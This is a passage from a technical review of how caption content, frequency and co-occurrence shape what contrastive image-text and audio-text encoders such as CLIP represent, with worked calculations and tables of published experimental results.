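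A model that relies on the numbers may produce poor embeddings when they are missing, even if it also learned something about the photographs. This control can't rule that out, because its models never relied on the numbers. Probing for objects in images that still have their numbers would be a better test, but Bleeker and colleagues measured only retrieval. The chance-level scores for VSE++ make it unlikely that it learned much about the photographs. For CLIP, part of the drop could come from the unfamiliar input.

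In a second version, each pair in a batch got a random number from a pool of about $2^n$ instead of a unique one, so many pairs shared a number when $n$ was small. As $n$ grew, scores without the numbers dropped further, with VSE++'s score eventually reaching zero, while scores with the numbers rose above those of a model trained on ordinary pairs. At $n = 0$, every pair had the same number, and CLIP performed as if there were none. Random bits in image-only training produced the same pattern.

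Bleeker and colleagues present the experiment as support for their theorem that encoders drop caption-specific details. Under the theorem, an encoder can still keep whatever all the captions share, but VSE++ lost even this. In the training data, a unique number identifies the image, so nothing else in the captions is needed for matching. The experiment is therefore good evidence that features compete, but it doesn't measure what happens to caption-specific details.

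### How much two remedies restored

Bleeker and colleagues tried to reduce the damage with latent target decoding, a method from their earlier work that gives the text encoder a second task. A decoder takes the embedding of a caption and tries to predict the vector that Sentence-BERT, a separate pretrained language model, assigns to the same caption. The prediction error, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}$, joins the contrastive loss in one of two ways. The simpler one is a weighted sum,

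$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}},$$

with $\beta = 1$. The other treats the error as a constraint with an upper bound $\eta$:

$$\max_{\lambda}\,\min\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} + \lambda\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}}{\eta} - 1\right).$$

Training minimises this expression over the network's weights and maximises it over $\lambda$. As long as the error is above $\eta$, the bracket is positive, so $\lambda$ keeps growing and gives the reconstruction task more weight until the error meets the bound.

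A text encoder that only copies the number would do badly at this task, because the number doesn't describe the scene. The image encoder has no such task but probably benefits indirectly, because recognising what is in a photograph helps match it to its caption once the caption embeddings reflect what the captions mean.

They also tested implicit feature modification, a method from Robinson and colleagues that lowers the similarity of the positive and raises that of the negatives. The table shows scores for models trained with unique numbers and tested without them. The percentages show how much of the drop each method recovered, relative to its own comparison runs.

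| Model and dataset | No remedy | Latent target decoding | Implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 436 | 464 (26%) | 495 (55%) |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 149 to 159 | 223 (25%) | 236 (26%) |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 3 | 275 (67%) | 3 (0%) |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 1 | 71 (19%) | 1 (0%) |

Implicit feature modification did not help VSE++, probably for the same reason it failed on CIFAR-MNIST: the number still separates the positive from every negative. CLIP starts with good features for photographs, so the method may only have had to slow the loss of those features.

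Latent target decoding helped in all four cases, but it relies on outside knowledge from Sentence-BERT, which already represents the meaning of sentences. The improvement therefore doesn't show that a better contrastive loss alone could have recovered the content. On ordinary data without numbers, the method raised VSE++'s scores by 11 points on Flickr30k and 7 on MS-COCO but left CLIP's unchanged. Bleeker and colleagues suggest that CLIP's pretraining had already supplied the extra features, or that the test doesn't require them.

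### Digits with incomplete captions

Every caption in these experiments includes the numbers, whereas real captions mention some properties of an image nearly always and others rarely. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects the encoders. They wanted to explain why CLIP-like models respond more strongly to objects than to attributes such as colour, even though attribute words are more common than object words in the captions of LAION-2B, a large web dataset. They proposed that the cause is how often captions mention a property when it appears in the image, rather than how common the word is overall.

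Schrodi and colleagues used their Multi-modal Attributes and Digits (MAD) dataset, in which each image shows one handwritten digit that varies in five ways. Its strokes are thicker, thinner or unchanged, and may have a swelling, fractures or both. The digit is large or small and has one of seven colours. A full caption gives the digit and one word for each property in random order, such as "swelling-thickening-6-red-small-fracture". The researchers kept the images the same and changed only which words the captions included. They trained small versions of CLIP, with six transformer layers in each encoder, on these pairs and averaged the results over three random starts.

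To measure what the encoders respond to, they defined the Matching Object Attribute Distance, or MOAD:

$$\text{MOAD} = \frac{1}{2|O|}\sum_{o \in O}\left(\text{sim}_o^+ - \text{sim}_o^-\right) - \frac{1}{2|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\left(\text{sim}_a^+ - \text{sim}_a^-\right).$$

$O$ is the set of objects, here the ten digits, and $A$ is the set of attribute values, such as red or large. For the digit 6, $\text{sim}_o^+$ is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of two different images that both show a 6, and $\text{sim}_o^-$ is the average similarity between an image with a 6 and one without. Their difference measures how much sharing a 6 increases similarity. The second sum measures the same effect for attributes. A positive MOAD means objects influence similarity more, a negative one means attributes do, and zero means no bias. The same formula works for captions and for any other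 two groups of factors.

Suppose an encoder represents only digit and colour, with perpendicular directions for different values. If digit makes up 80% of each embedding's squared length and colour 20%, sharing a digit raises similarity by 0.8 and sharing a colour raises it by 0.2, so MOAD is 0.3. An even split gives 0, and an encoder of digits alone gives 0.5. MOAD therefore measures how strongly a factor affects similarity, not whether a probe could read it. In the 80–20 example, a probe could read both factors perfectly.

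Schrodi and colleagues then trained five models that differed only in which factor the captions always named. Each caption also named one other factor, chosen at random, so each of the remaining five had a caption presence of 20%. Every model was biased towards the factor that its captions always named. Such a factor helps to match five times as many pairs as one with a caption presence of 20%. Hermann and Lampinen's supervised networks had favoured whichever factor was easier to read, but in MAD the experimenters could choose which factor a model favoured by rewriting the captions.

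In another set of runs, captions always named the digit and one to five of the attributes. As the number of attributes rose, the bias towards digits fell and the models classified the images more accurately. The pattern was similar at several embedding widths.

### Why the image encoder is more biased

In these experiments, the image encoder was more biased than the text encoder. Schrodi and colleagues attribute this to the different information each encoder receives. The text encoder receives the caption, so it can represent exactly what the caption mentions, since the matching image should contain it. The image encoder must produce one embedding without access to the caption, so it does best by emphasising what captions are most likely to mention and giving less weight to everything else.

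A simplified calculation reproduces this pattern. Let $d$ be a direction for the image's digit and $a_1, \dots, a_5$ directions for its five attribute values, all perpendicular and of length one. Suppose that captions name the digit and $k$ random attributes, and that the text encoder gives each word equal weight. The image embedding with the highest average similarity to all possible captions points along their mean, which is proportional to

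$$d + \frac{k}{5}\,(a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4 + a_5).$$

| Attributes named per caption | Digit's share of the text embedding | Digit's share of the image embedding | MOAD of the image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 33% | 56% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 25% | 36% | 0.11 |
| 4 | 20% | 24% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 17% | 17% | 0 |

Each share is a fraction of an embedding's squared length. The bias falls as captions name more attributes, and the image encoder is more biased than the text encoder until captions name everything. When captions name one attribute, each attribute still gets about 3% of the image embedding's squared length. In this calculation, a factor is weak if only some captions mention it, but it disappears only if none do. The calculation covers only alignment and holds the text embeddings fixed, so real encoders could reach a different solution.

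Another experiment separated caption presence from word frequency. The captions always named the digit, and Schrodi and colleagues used four steps to raise each attribute's chance of being named. The caption presence values in the table are derived from the word frequencies they report.

| Setting | Caption presence of the digit | Caption presence of the attributes | MOAD of the image encoder at widths 12, 15 and 18 |
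|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% to 70% | 0.41, 0.40, 0.34 |
| B | 100% | 47% to 80% | 0.34, 0.25, 0.31 |
| C | 100% | 73% to 90% | 0.29, 0.30, 0.29 |
| D | 100% | 100% | 0.14, 0.17, 0.22 |

In setting A, every digit word and attribute word occurs in 10% of captions, and the models are strongly biased towards digits. In setting D, "large" occurs in 50% of captions and each digit in 10%, but the models are still biased towards digits. Word frequency therefore cannot be the main cause.

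Setting D also shows that caption presence doesn't fully explain the bias. Its captions always name all six factors, and the simplified calculation gives a bias of zero, but the measured bias is 0.14 to 0.22. One likely reason is that identifying the digit rules out nine tenths of the negatives, whereas identifying size or swelling rules out only half. Digits may also be easier to recognise than some of the attributes. MAD could separate these possibilities if all its factors had the same number of values.

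Schrodi and colleagues also attribute the modality gap, the tendency of CLIP-like models to place images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space, to incomplete captions. Their evidence is that on MAD the gap shrank as captions named more attributes and closed when they named all of them. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the gap to training dynamics. In their account, the two encoders start out with tight, well-separated clusters. Gradient descent first flattens each cluster along the line between them, then aligns matching pairs only in the other directions, so the clusters stay apart.

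### Factors that captions never name

In MAD, every factor appears in at least some captions. Cai and colleagues studied the case where captions never mention a factor, and proved that the best encoder then ignores it. Besides the simulations with Gaussian variables, they ran experiments on two image datasets.

MPI3D-Complex contains 460,800 photographs of real objects, one for each combination of seven independent factors. The objects come in four colours, four shapes (a coffee cup, a tennis ball, a croissant and a beer cup) and two sizes. The photographs use three camera heights, three background colours, and 40 object positions along each of two axes. Cai and colleagues wrote captions from templates. The shortest captions included only the object's colour, and longer ones added shape, size, camera height and background colour, in that order. No caption included the object's position.

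They trained a ResNet-18 image encoder and a small text encoder for each setting, froze them, and ran linear and nonlinear probes for all seven factors. They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. Probes generally read the factors named in the captions accurately and the others poorly. The two kinds of probe differed notably only on size, which the nonlinear probe read better when captions named it. Since the photographs were the same in every setting, adding a word to the captions was enough to make a factor readable.

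The loss in this experiment partly rewarded the image encoder for representing factors that the captions didn't name. The negatives included other images as well as other captions, so the encoder could lower part of the loss by separating two images with the same caption. Apparently this benefit was too small to outweigh the resulting reduction in alignment.

However, the embeddings were much narrower than CLIP's, which have hundreds of dimensions. Cai and colleagues set the width to the number of accurately named factors, with a minimum of three. They varied the width only for captions that name colour alone. With one dimension, probes read colour less reliably. With two, three or four, they read it almost perfectly, but the other factors remained hard to read despite the spare dimensions.

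In the earlier construction, an image encoder stores size in an unused dimension and the model lowers its temperature to compensate. Cai and colleagues fixed the temperature at 1, so storing size there would have weakened the match between images and captions without helping the image-caption comparisons. CLIP learns its temperature, but these experiments don't test whether it would use spare dimensions this way.

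Another version of the experiment used captions that named all five factors but often got some of them wrong. For each affected factor, a random value replaced the one in the caption 90% of the time, sometimes matching the right value by chance. Probes recovered these factors about as poorly as omitted ones. With replacement this frequent, though, a size word is right only 55% of the time and a shape word 32.5% of the time. Such words carry about 1% of the information that accurate ones would, so this test is close to complete omission and doesn't show what a few mistakes would do.

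### When unnamed factors depend on named ones

In MPI3D-Complex, a probe can't infer an unnamed factor from a named one because the factors are independent. Causal3DIdent, Cai and colleagues' other dataset, has factors that influence each other. Its computer-rendered images show one of seven shapes, such as a teapot or a dragon, under a coloured spotlight. The object's horizontal and vertical positions, $x$ and $y$, each take the values 0, 1 or 2, and the spotlight's position $p$ lies anywhere between 0 and 1. These positions affect the colours:

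$$\text{object colour} = \frac{x+y}{6} + \frac{u_1}{3}, \qquad \text{spotlight colour} = \frac{p+u_2}{2},$$

$$\text{background colour} = \frac{p + \text{spotlight colour} + u_3}{3},$$

where $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are independent random numbers, evenly spread between 0 and 1. The object's shape and its three rotation angles are independent of everything else.

Cai and colleagues added factors to the captions one at a time, starting with shape, and trained new encoders on 80,000 images for each setting. The table shows the share of an unnamed colour's variance that a probe could predict if the embedding contained only what the captions name, calculated from the formulas. Captions describe the spotlight's position with five phrases, such as "northwest", so they leave out 4% of the variance in position. The fourth row of the table accounts for this loss.

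| Factors that captions name | Object colour | Spotlight colour | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shape, horizontal position | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Shape, both positions | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Shape, both positions, spotlight position | 80% | 48% | 62% |
| The same, plus object colour | Named | 48% | 62% |
| The same, plus spotlight colour | Named | Named | At most 71% |

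The measured results follow the same order. When captions mentioned only the shape, probes could predict only the shape. When captions also mentioned horizontal position, probes could partly predict the object's colour, although no caption mentioned colour. Mentioning the spotlight's position made the spotlight and background colours more predictable. The rotation angles, which cannot be inferred from the captions or any other factor, remained hard to predict in all settings.

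In this dataset, a probe could predict 80% of the variance in colour from position alone, although that score would usually count as good evidence that the encoder represents colour. A score above the calculated limit for position alone would show that the encoder had kept something about colour itself. An experimenter could also change only the object's colour and see whether the embedding changes, which is easy with rendered images and much harder with photographs.

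The text encoders departed from the theorem in one respect. Each caption followed one of five sentence templates, chosen independently of the image. An optimal text encoder should ignore the template, but probes could partly tell which one a caption used, especially in the experiments on omission. Practical training can therefore leave some useless information in an embedding. Factors that captions name can also lose detail. Captions reduced continuous colours to colour names, and probes read the spotlight's colour somewhat less accurately than the discrete factors, though still fairly well.

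### What each design controls

| | Matching numbers | MAD | MPI3D-Complex and Causal3DIdent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the experimenters change | Whether images and captions share an added number | How often captions name each factor | Which factors captions name |
| Caption presence of the factors under study | The same in all runs | 20% to 100% | 0% or 100% |
| Main measurement | Retrieval | Influence on similarity | Probes |
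| Main effect | Loss of ordinary content | More or less weight on a factor | Factor readable or hardly readable |

In the experiment with matching numbers, the captions still describe the baseball player, so an encoder could use the player for matching. This content disappears because the number is easier to use and makes it unnecessary. In the experiments with complete omission, no caption mentions the missing factor, so it would be useless for matching even without competition from other features. Calling both results feature suppression hides this difference, which affects the choice of remedy. Harder negatives can make the baseball player useful again by making the number less useful. When captions never mention size, harder negatives can't make it useful for matching, but adding it to the captions can.

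MAD lies between the two, since a factor named in 20% of captions is useful for only those pairs and competes with a factor that is useful for all of them. None of the designs covers a caption presence between zero and 20%. The simplified calculation suggests that a factor in this range would shrink gradually, but a limited embedding width might remove it well before its caption presence reaches zero. Running Cai and colleagues' probes on models trained on MAD would also help. MOAD shows that rarely captioned factors have little influence on similarity, but only a probe could show whether the embedding still contains them accurately.

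### Co-occurrence

These designs don't vary how often two concepts appear together. The links between concepts in Causal3DIdent have a fixed strength, and Cai and colleagues changed the captions while leaving those links as they were. A brief search turned up no toy image-text study from 2025 or 2026 that directly varies how often two concepts appear together and holds everything else fixed, though one may exist.

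Several recent papers report closely related experiments. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) uses synthetic test images of many concept pairs but does not control how often the words co-occur in the web dataset it studies. *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* compares combinations of objects and attributes that occurred in training with combinations that did not. Across nine versions of CLIP, accuracy was highest when the models had seen all the combinations in a test item and lowest when they had seen none. This comparison covers only whether a combination occurs at all, which is the extreme case of how often it occurs.

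*How can embedding models bind concepts?* examines small transformer models trained from scratch on controlled data. They learned to connect objects with their properties in new combinations once the training data covered enough combinations. The paper concludes that CLIP's failure to do so isn't a basic limit of embedding models. Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, also look to the training data to explain why CLIP mixes up which colour belongs to which object. They note that adding hard negatives or changing the architecture had not fully solved the problem.

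MAD would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could give each digit a usual colour, have it appear in that colour 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the time, keep every caption complete, and then probe for colour on images where digit and colour are independent. The earlier calculation with colours and shapes suggests that co-occurrence might lead encoders to leave factors out. If it does, colour should become harder to read from the encoder's output as the correlation rises, even though every caption names it.

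## Experiments that change real training data

Experiments on toy datasets show that rewriting captions can change what an encoder represents. To test whether this holds for real photographs and recordings, researchers have to alter a real corpus or the training loss and retrain the model. These experiments can still establish causation, although one change to real captions usually alters several things at once.

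### Cutting captions short

After their experiments on MAD, Schrodi and colleagues trained three CLIP models on about 9.3 million pairs from CC12M, a collection of captioned web images. The first model received full captions. For the second, they randomly dropped either the first or the second half of each caption, and for the third they kept one random quarter. The images and all other settings stayed the same.

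The model with full captions had the smallest modality gap and the lowest learned temperature. It also retrieved matches more accurately than the model with half captions, although the two ended training with almost the same validation loss.

Schrodi and colleagues reported neither object bias nor attribute recognition for the CC12M models, so the experiment shows that shorter captions harm matching on real data, but not which concepts the image encoder left out. Even with those measurements, it would be a weak test of caption presence, because random cuts make object words and attribute words rarer by about the same proportion. In the earlier simplified calculation, only the ratio between them affects the image encoder's bias. A closer counterpart to MAD would delete only the colour words from CC12M's captions and then probe for colour.

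### More speech data, less emotion

Abdul Basit Tonmoy's *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* examines how a series of changes to an audio corpus affects a model's encoding of one attribute, the emotion in a speaker's voice. The model adds trainable audio layers to a frozen two-billion-parameter network that already embeds text and images. The text embeddings never change, so training can change only the audio embeddings. The model classifies a clip by picking the class name whose text embedding is most similar to the clip's.

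Tonmoy first added speech to the training data, including about 150,000 clips of single spoken words and 70,000 of people reading aloud. The model became much better at recognising 35 spoken keywords but worse at recognising emotions in RAVDESS, a set of recordings by actors.

One possible explanation was that the model lacked the capacity to learn both skills. To test this, Tonmoy fine-tuned it on CREMA-D, in which 91 actors speak the same twelve sentences in six emotions. Another possible explanation was that the corpus contained too little about emotion, so a second run used 29,428 clips whose captions mention a vocal emotion or a sound such as laughing or crying, taken from ordinary audio collections.

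| Training data | Keyword accuracy | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added speech | 13.3% | 34.8% |
| After the added speech | 89.4% | 21.1% |
| Then CREMA-D (7,442 clips), 2.6 passes | 84.5% | 50.8% |
| Then CREMA-D, about 7 passes | 83.2% | 53.7% |
| Then 29,428 clips with emotion captions, 2.6 passes | 92.9% | 21.0% |

Fine-tuning on the small corpus more than restored emotion recognition and lowered keyword recognition by about five points, so lack of capacity was not the problem. Fine-tuning on the larger corpus had no effect on emotion recognition. Too little training is an unlikely reason, because the larger corpus has four times as many clips, and 2.6 passes over it took about 600 training steps instead of 150. The fine-tuning did not damage the model in general, since no score on a set of nine audio tasks fell by more than 0.9 points. Using all 2,048 dimensions of the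 embedding instead of the usual 1,024 recovered only 18% of the drop in emotion recognition that the added speech had caused.

All these scores depend on the audio embedding matching the right emotion word. Tonmoy did not train a probe for emotion, so the emotion information may have stayed in the embedding without being aligned with the text. The rapid recovery on CREMA-D is as consistent with this explanation as with the claim that the model had stopped encoding emotion. Probing the same frozen model before and after the speech was added would distinguish between the two explanations.

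### Caption collision

Tonmoy attributes the difference between the two corpora to the cues that separate a clip from its negatives. If a caption describes a man yelling with ducks nearby, the ducks are usually enough to find the match. In CREMA-D, the sentences are the same for every emotion, so there are far fewer other cues. Tonmoy proposes that contrastive training encodes an attribute only when the negatives cannot be separated without it. This is close to Robinson and colleagues' second proposition, in which a factor shared by the positive and all the negatives cannot help to match them.

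Tonmoy draws 128 items at random from a corpus and calculates the percentage that have exactly the same caption as another item in the draw. This *collision rate* is meant to predict, from the captions alone, what the corpus can teach. It is 55.6% for CREMA-D, 3.8% for the corpus with emotion captions, and 0.6% for the spoken words, whose captions differ from one another almost completely.

The collision rate indirectly measures what the rule requires. Two clips with identical captions have the same emotion label, so comparing them teaches the model nothing about emotion. If every caption were "a person speaking", the collision rate would be 100% and the model would learn no emotion from the corpus. The useful negatives differ in emotion and in little else.

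CREMA-D has many such negatives, but fewer than the paper suggests. It has twelve sentences, so two random clips share one only about one time in twelve, whereas Tonmoy writes that two clips in a batch typically don't differ in what is said. Suppose that captions give the sentence and the emotion, that both are evenly distributed, and that the temperature is very low, as in the earlier calculation with colours and shapes. Of 127 negatives, about 10.6 then have the same sentence as the positive, and 1.8 of these also have the same emotion. An encoder that captures only the sentence rules out most negatives but still has a loss of 2.41 nats. Adding emotion lowers the loss to 0.89, so emotion is well worth encoding too.

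### Changing the captions but not the audio

Tonmoy tested the rule in two ways on the clips with emotion captions. The first test grouped clips with similar scenes into the same batch, using embeddings of the captions without their emotion words. The average similarity between a caption and its closest competitor rose from 0.83 to 0.89. Emotion accuracy was 22.2%, compared with 23.1% for random batches. The collision rate was still about 4%, and Tonmoy concludes that the remaining differences between captions were enough to separate the clips.

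In the second test, Tonmoy replaced each caption with one of 16 standard phrases, such as "Speech with an angry tone, spoken by a person". This raised the collision rate to 98%. On the same audio, emotion accuracy averaged 31.0% over three runs, compared with 22.1% for the original captions. Keyword accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.3%.

The second test shows that the captions caused the improvement, but possibly not for the reason Tonmoy gives. After the captions were rewritten, the model could no longer use the ducks to tell clips apart, but the text embedding that each clip had to match also changed. The embedding of "a man yelling, ducks nearby" is partly about ducks, whereas the new caption's embedding is mostly about an angry voice. Training the audio embedding to match the new caption could improve emotion recognition whatever the negatives are. A more precise test would keep the detailed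 captions and choose negatives that describe the same scene with a different emotion.

The evidence also comes from only one author and one base model, and the experiments before the two caption tests were each run only once. Nearly all the emotion results use RAVDESS. Both RAVDESS and CREMA-D consist of actors repeating fixed sentences, so this similarity may explain some of the recovery on CREMA-D. On IEMOCAP, which has improvised speech, the rewritten captions raised accuracy only from 20.4% to 22.3%, although the gain appeared in all three runs.

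### Whether naming a concept is enough

Schrodi and colleagues concluded that a model becomes biased towards a concept when captions are likely to name it whenever it is present. Every caption in Tonmoy's larger corpus named a vocal emotion or sound, but emotion recognition did not improve, so naming a concept in captions is not enough to improve its recognition.

The two results are compatible because the rest of the caption differs between the datasets. MAD's factors vary independently, so each added word rules out negatives that the others don't. In the audio captions, the scene usually rules out nearly all the negatives, leaving few for emotion to rule out. Bleeker and colleagues' matching numbers had the same effect on photographs, even though the captions still described the scene.

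The experiments on MPI3D-Complex and Causal3DIdent suggest that a feature is encoded only if the caption names it or names something that correlates with it. Tonmoy's results on spoken words are consistent with this. The captions gave only the word, and emotion accuracy fell.

Tonmoy's "only when" is too strict, though. Before training on the added speech, the model already recognised emotion 34.8% of the time. It had been trained on a large mixed corpus that nobody had designed to make emotion necessary. The incentive to encode a feature is better treated as a matter of degree, equal to how much the feature lowers the loss once the model has used its other features. This incentive is zero if captions carry no information about the feature, and close to zero if other details already identify the match.

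### Rewarding every word in the caption

If a model ignores some words because the rest of the caption is enough to match it to the image, a loss that rewards each word separately should recover some of what the model missed. In *SuperCLIP*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested such a loss on image-caption pairs from the web dataset DataComp.

Their counts show how rarely CLIP needs a fine detail to match an image with its caption. Among 10 million captions, 219 contain both "bear" and "river", and only two of these also indicate whether something is inside or outside. A batch of 16,384 pairs that includes one bear-and-river caption contains on average 0.36 others. About 70% of the time there are no others, so the two nouns are enough to identify the match even if the caption also gives the bear's position.

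SuperCLIP adds a single linear layer that predicts the caption's words from the image encoder's features. If $x_c$ is the layer's score for word $c$, the extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} = -\sum_c \hat{y}_c \log\frac{e^{x_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{x_{c'}}}.$$

The target $\hat{y}_c$ is zero for words not in the caption. The other targets add up to one, with larger values for rarer words. This loss uses no negative pairs, so predicting "inside" lowers it even when "bear" and "river" are enough to identify the image.

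Zhao and colleagues trained both models on the original short captions, on longer machine-written ones, and on a combination of the two. The table shows results for their smaller models after 512 million training samples. Classification is the average accuracy over 38 datasets, and retrieval is how often the correct COCO image ranks first for a caption.

| Training captions | Model | Classification | Image retrieval |
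|---|---|---|---|
| Short | CLIP | 43.4% | 29.0% |
| Short | SuperCLIP | 44.5% | 31.3% |
| Long | CLIP | 27.8% | 23.6% |
| Long | SuperCLIP | 31.4% | 30.6% |
| 80% short, 20% long | CLIP | 42.8% | 32.7% |
| Short for matching, long for word prediction | SuperCLIP | 45.1% | 34.1% |

Long captions name more of what an image shows, but CLIP did worse on both retrieval and classification when trained on them. SuperCLIP's word prediction recovered nearly all of the drop in retrieval but little of the drop in classification, where its score still fell by 13 points. The drop in classification may have little to do with missing visual features, because the classification tests use short class names as text, which look very different from the long captions used in training.

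SuperCLIP also reduced the dominance of object words. Zhao and colleagues ranked 992 common words by their average similarity to the COCO images whose captions contain them. "Zebras" and "giraffes" ranked highest for CLIP, while SuperCLIP's top 20 included "sleeping" and "inside". The standard deviation across words fell from 0.034 with CLIP to 0.021 with SuperCLIP. This is better evidence for the ignored-words explanation than the general accuracy gains, which an extra training signal might produce in several ways. However, similarity depends on both encoders, so it doesn't show whether CLIP's image embeddings lacked the information.

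### Long captions and their first sentences

Long captions usually begin with a one-sentence summary. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) argue that this sentence acts as a shortcut, because it is often enough to identify the image without the details that follow. They studied Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on 1.2 million images with captions of about 170 tokens (words or parts of words). On the DOCCI benchmark, swapping the first and fourth sentences of the captions lowered image retrieval by 9.7 points, and deleting the first sentence lowered it by 17.1.

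The deletion also removes real information, so the drop alone does not prove that the model neglects the rest. The training experiment is more informative. Long-CLIP trains on each full caption and, separately, on its first sentence. Lavoie and colleagues kept the full caption but replaced the separate first sentence with all the other sentences. With the same number of passes through the data, image retrieval rose from 75.2% to 80.9% on DOCCI and from 82.7% to 92.6% on Urban1k, a benchmark of city scenes. They also changed SmartCLIP, which trains on the opening part of each caption, to start from the second sentence instead of the first, and its Urban1k score rose from 87.4% to 90.1%.

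The full captions already contained the details, but these had more effect once the model also had to match images to captions without the summary. But this change also trained the text encoder more on later sentences, and we can't tell from the retrieval scores which encoder improved.

In *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions*, Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues (2026) isolated the text encoder by freezing the image encoder of BLIP, another image-text model, and training only the text side on different descriptions of 500,000 images. The table shows how often the correct DOCCI description ranked first for an image.

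| Text used for fine-tuning | Correct description ranked first |
|---|---|
| None (original BLIP) | 49.5% |
| Original short caption | 40.4% |
| Original caption and one generated caption | 33.7% |
| Original caption and five generated captions | 30.1% |
| One paragraph | 65.8% |
| Original caption, one generated caption and one false caption as a hard negative | 23.0% |

Training on paragraphs improved retrieval by 16 points without changing the image embeddings. The embeddings must therefore have already contained useful details that the original text encoder couldn't match. A model's failure on a long description is not enough to conclude that its image encoder suppressed something.

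Training on more captions per image did not give the same benefit as training on paragraphs. Ghazanfari and colleagues measured retrieval on DOCCI descriptions while varying how many tokens the text encoder read. After training on short captions only, retrieval stopped improving or got worse beyond the first 40 to 60 tokens, but after training on paragraphs it kept improving up to 128 tokens.

The false captions resembled the true ones but contained factual errors. Adding one per image lowered the score by nearly 11 points. Ghazanfari and colleagues suggest that the text encoder learned distinctions that the frozen image embeddings could not support. If so, hard negatives can recover a feature only when the encoder that lacks it is not frozen.

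Hard negatives can also create shortcuts. In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) compared models on SugarCrepe, which tests whether a model prefers a true caption to a slightly altered one, and on SugarCrepe++. In SugarCrepe++, the model must prefer both of two differently worded true captions to the false one. DAC-LLM, a model trained on hard negatives, scored 74.6% on SugarCrepe's word-swap questions, compared with about 63% for OpenAI's CLIP models. On SugarCrepe++ it scored 32.2%, below CLIP's 44% to 46%. The models also differ in training data, but the reversal suggests that DAC-LLM had learned something specific to altered captions.

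Pham and colleagues instead made the positives shorter. A long caption lets a model find the right image by checking for "red", "couch" and several other words separately. The phrase "a red couch" is harder to match this way, because many other images contain a couch and something red. They fine-tuned SigLIP, a CLIP-like model with a different contrastive loss, on full captions and the noun phrases they contain. Accuracy on questions that swap attributes was 78.5%, up from 74.2% when the model was fine-tuned on the same captions without separate phrases. Adding a second loss, which compares each phrase with the most relevant parts of the image, raised it only to 78.8%. The complete method lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.9% to 73.5%.

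Pham and colleagues' phrases contain no information that the full captions lack. They improved the model by leaving out other words that could identify the image, which supports the idea that a feature must be needed to identify the image as well as named in the caption. Schrodi and colleagues' truncated captions made retrieval worse, but they replaced the full captions, whereas Pham and colleagues' phrases were added to them.

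### CLIP and DINO on the same images

DINO, an image-only method, trains a network to give consistent outputs for different views of an image. Released CLIP and DINO models differ in both objective and training data. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled for the training data by training both models from scratch on the same 10 million images, with the same architecture and 20 passes through the data. Only CLIP received the captions. The table compares linear-probe accuracy.

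| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |

Captions made a large difference for cars and birds but not for general categories or flowers. One plausible reason is that web captions often name a car's make and model, so small differences between cars would help match images to captions. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues did not check how often captions named each category.

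CLIP was also better at distinguishing text inside images. For pictures that each showed a different letter or number, the average similarity between embeddings was 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, so CLIP separated the characters more. For simple patterns such as dots and grids, the average was 0.497 in CLIP and 0.478 in DINO. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that DINO is more sensitive to visual structure, but a difference of 0.019 between two models with different embedding spaces is weak support. In image pairs on which the models disagreed strongly, CLIP tended to group images by object type or written text, and DINO by colour and style.

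When each encoder was connected to the language model Vicuna-7B, the CLIP version answered 47.5% of questions about text in images correctly, and the DINO version 40.0%. The two were almost equal on questions about general content, reasoning and charts. With Qwen2-7B as the language model, the gap on text questions shrank from 7.5 to 3.8 points, and CLIP gained a lead of 3.9 points on general questions. The size of these gaps therefore depends partly on how well the language model can use the embedding, as well as on what the embedding contains.

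*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a similar contrast in released models. It uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. One direction in CLIP responded to car accidents and plane crashes in both photographs and cartoons. In DINOv2, a successor to DINO, the same images activated several directions for visual details such as crumpled metal. However, the two models had different training data, and a probe may still easily read a concept that is spread over several directions.

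Liu and colleagues' comparison changes the training objective as well as the presence of captions. DINO uses no negative pairs, so the effect of language cannot be separated from that of contrastive matching. Training SimCLR on the same images would help, because it uses negatives but no text. Scale may also matter. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) extends this kind of matched comparison from 10 million images to 2 billion.

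## What released models show about frequency, co-occurrence and omission

Few groups can afford to retrain a large image-text model for every question about its data, so most evidence at web scale comes from existing models. Researchers count words in the training captions, test the model on many concepts, and look for a relationship between the counts and accuracy. Because they didn't control the counts, any other difference between common and rare concepts could also explain a difference in accuracy.

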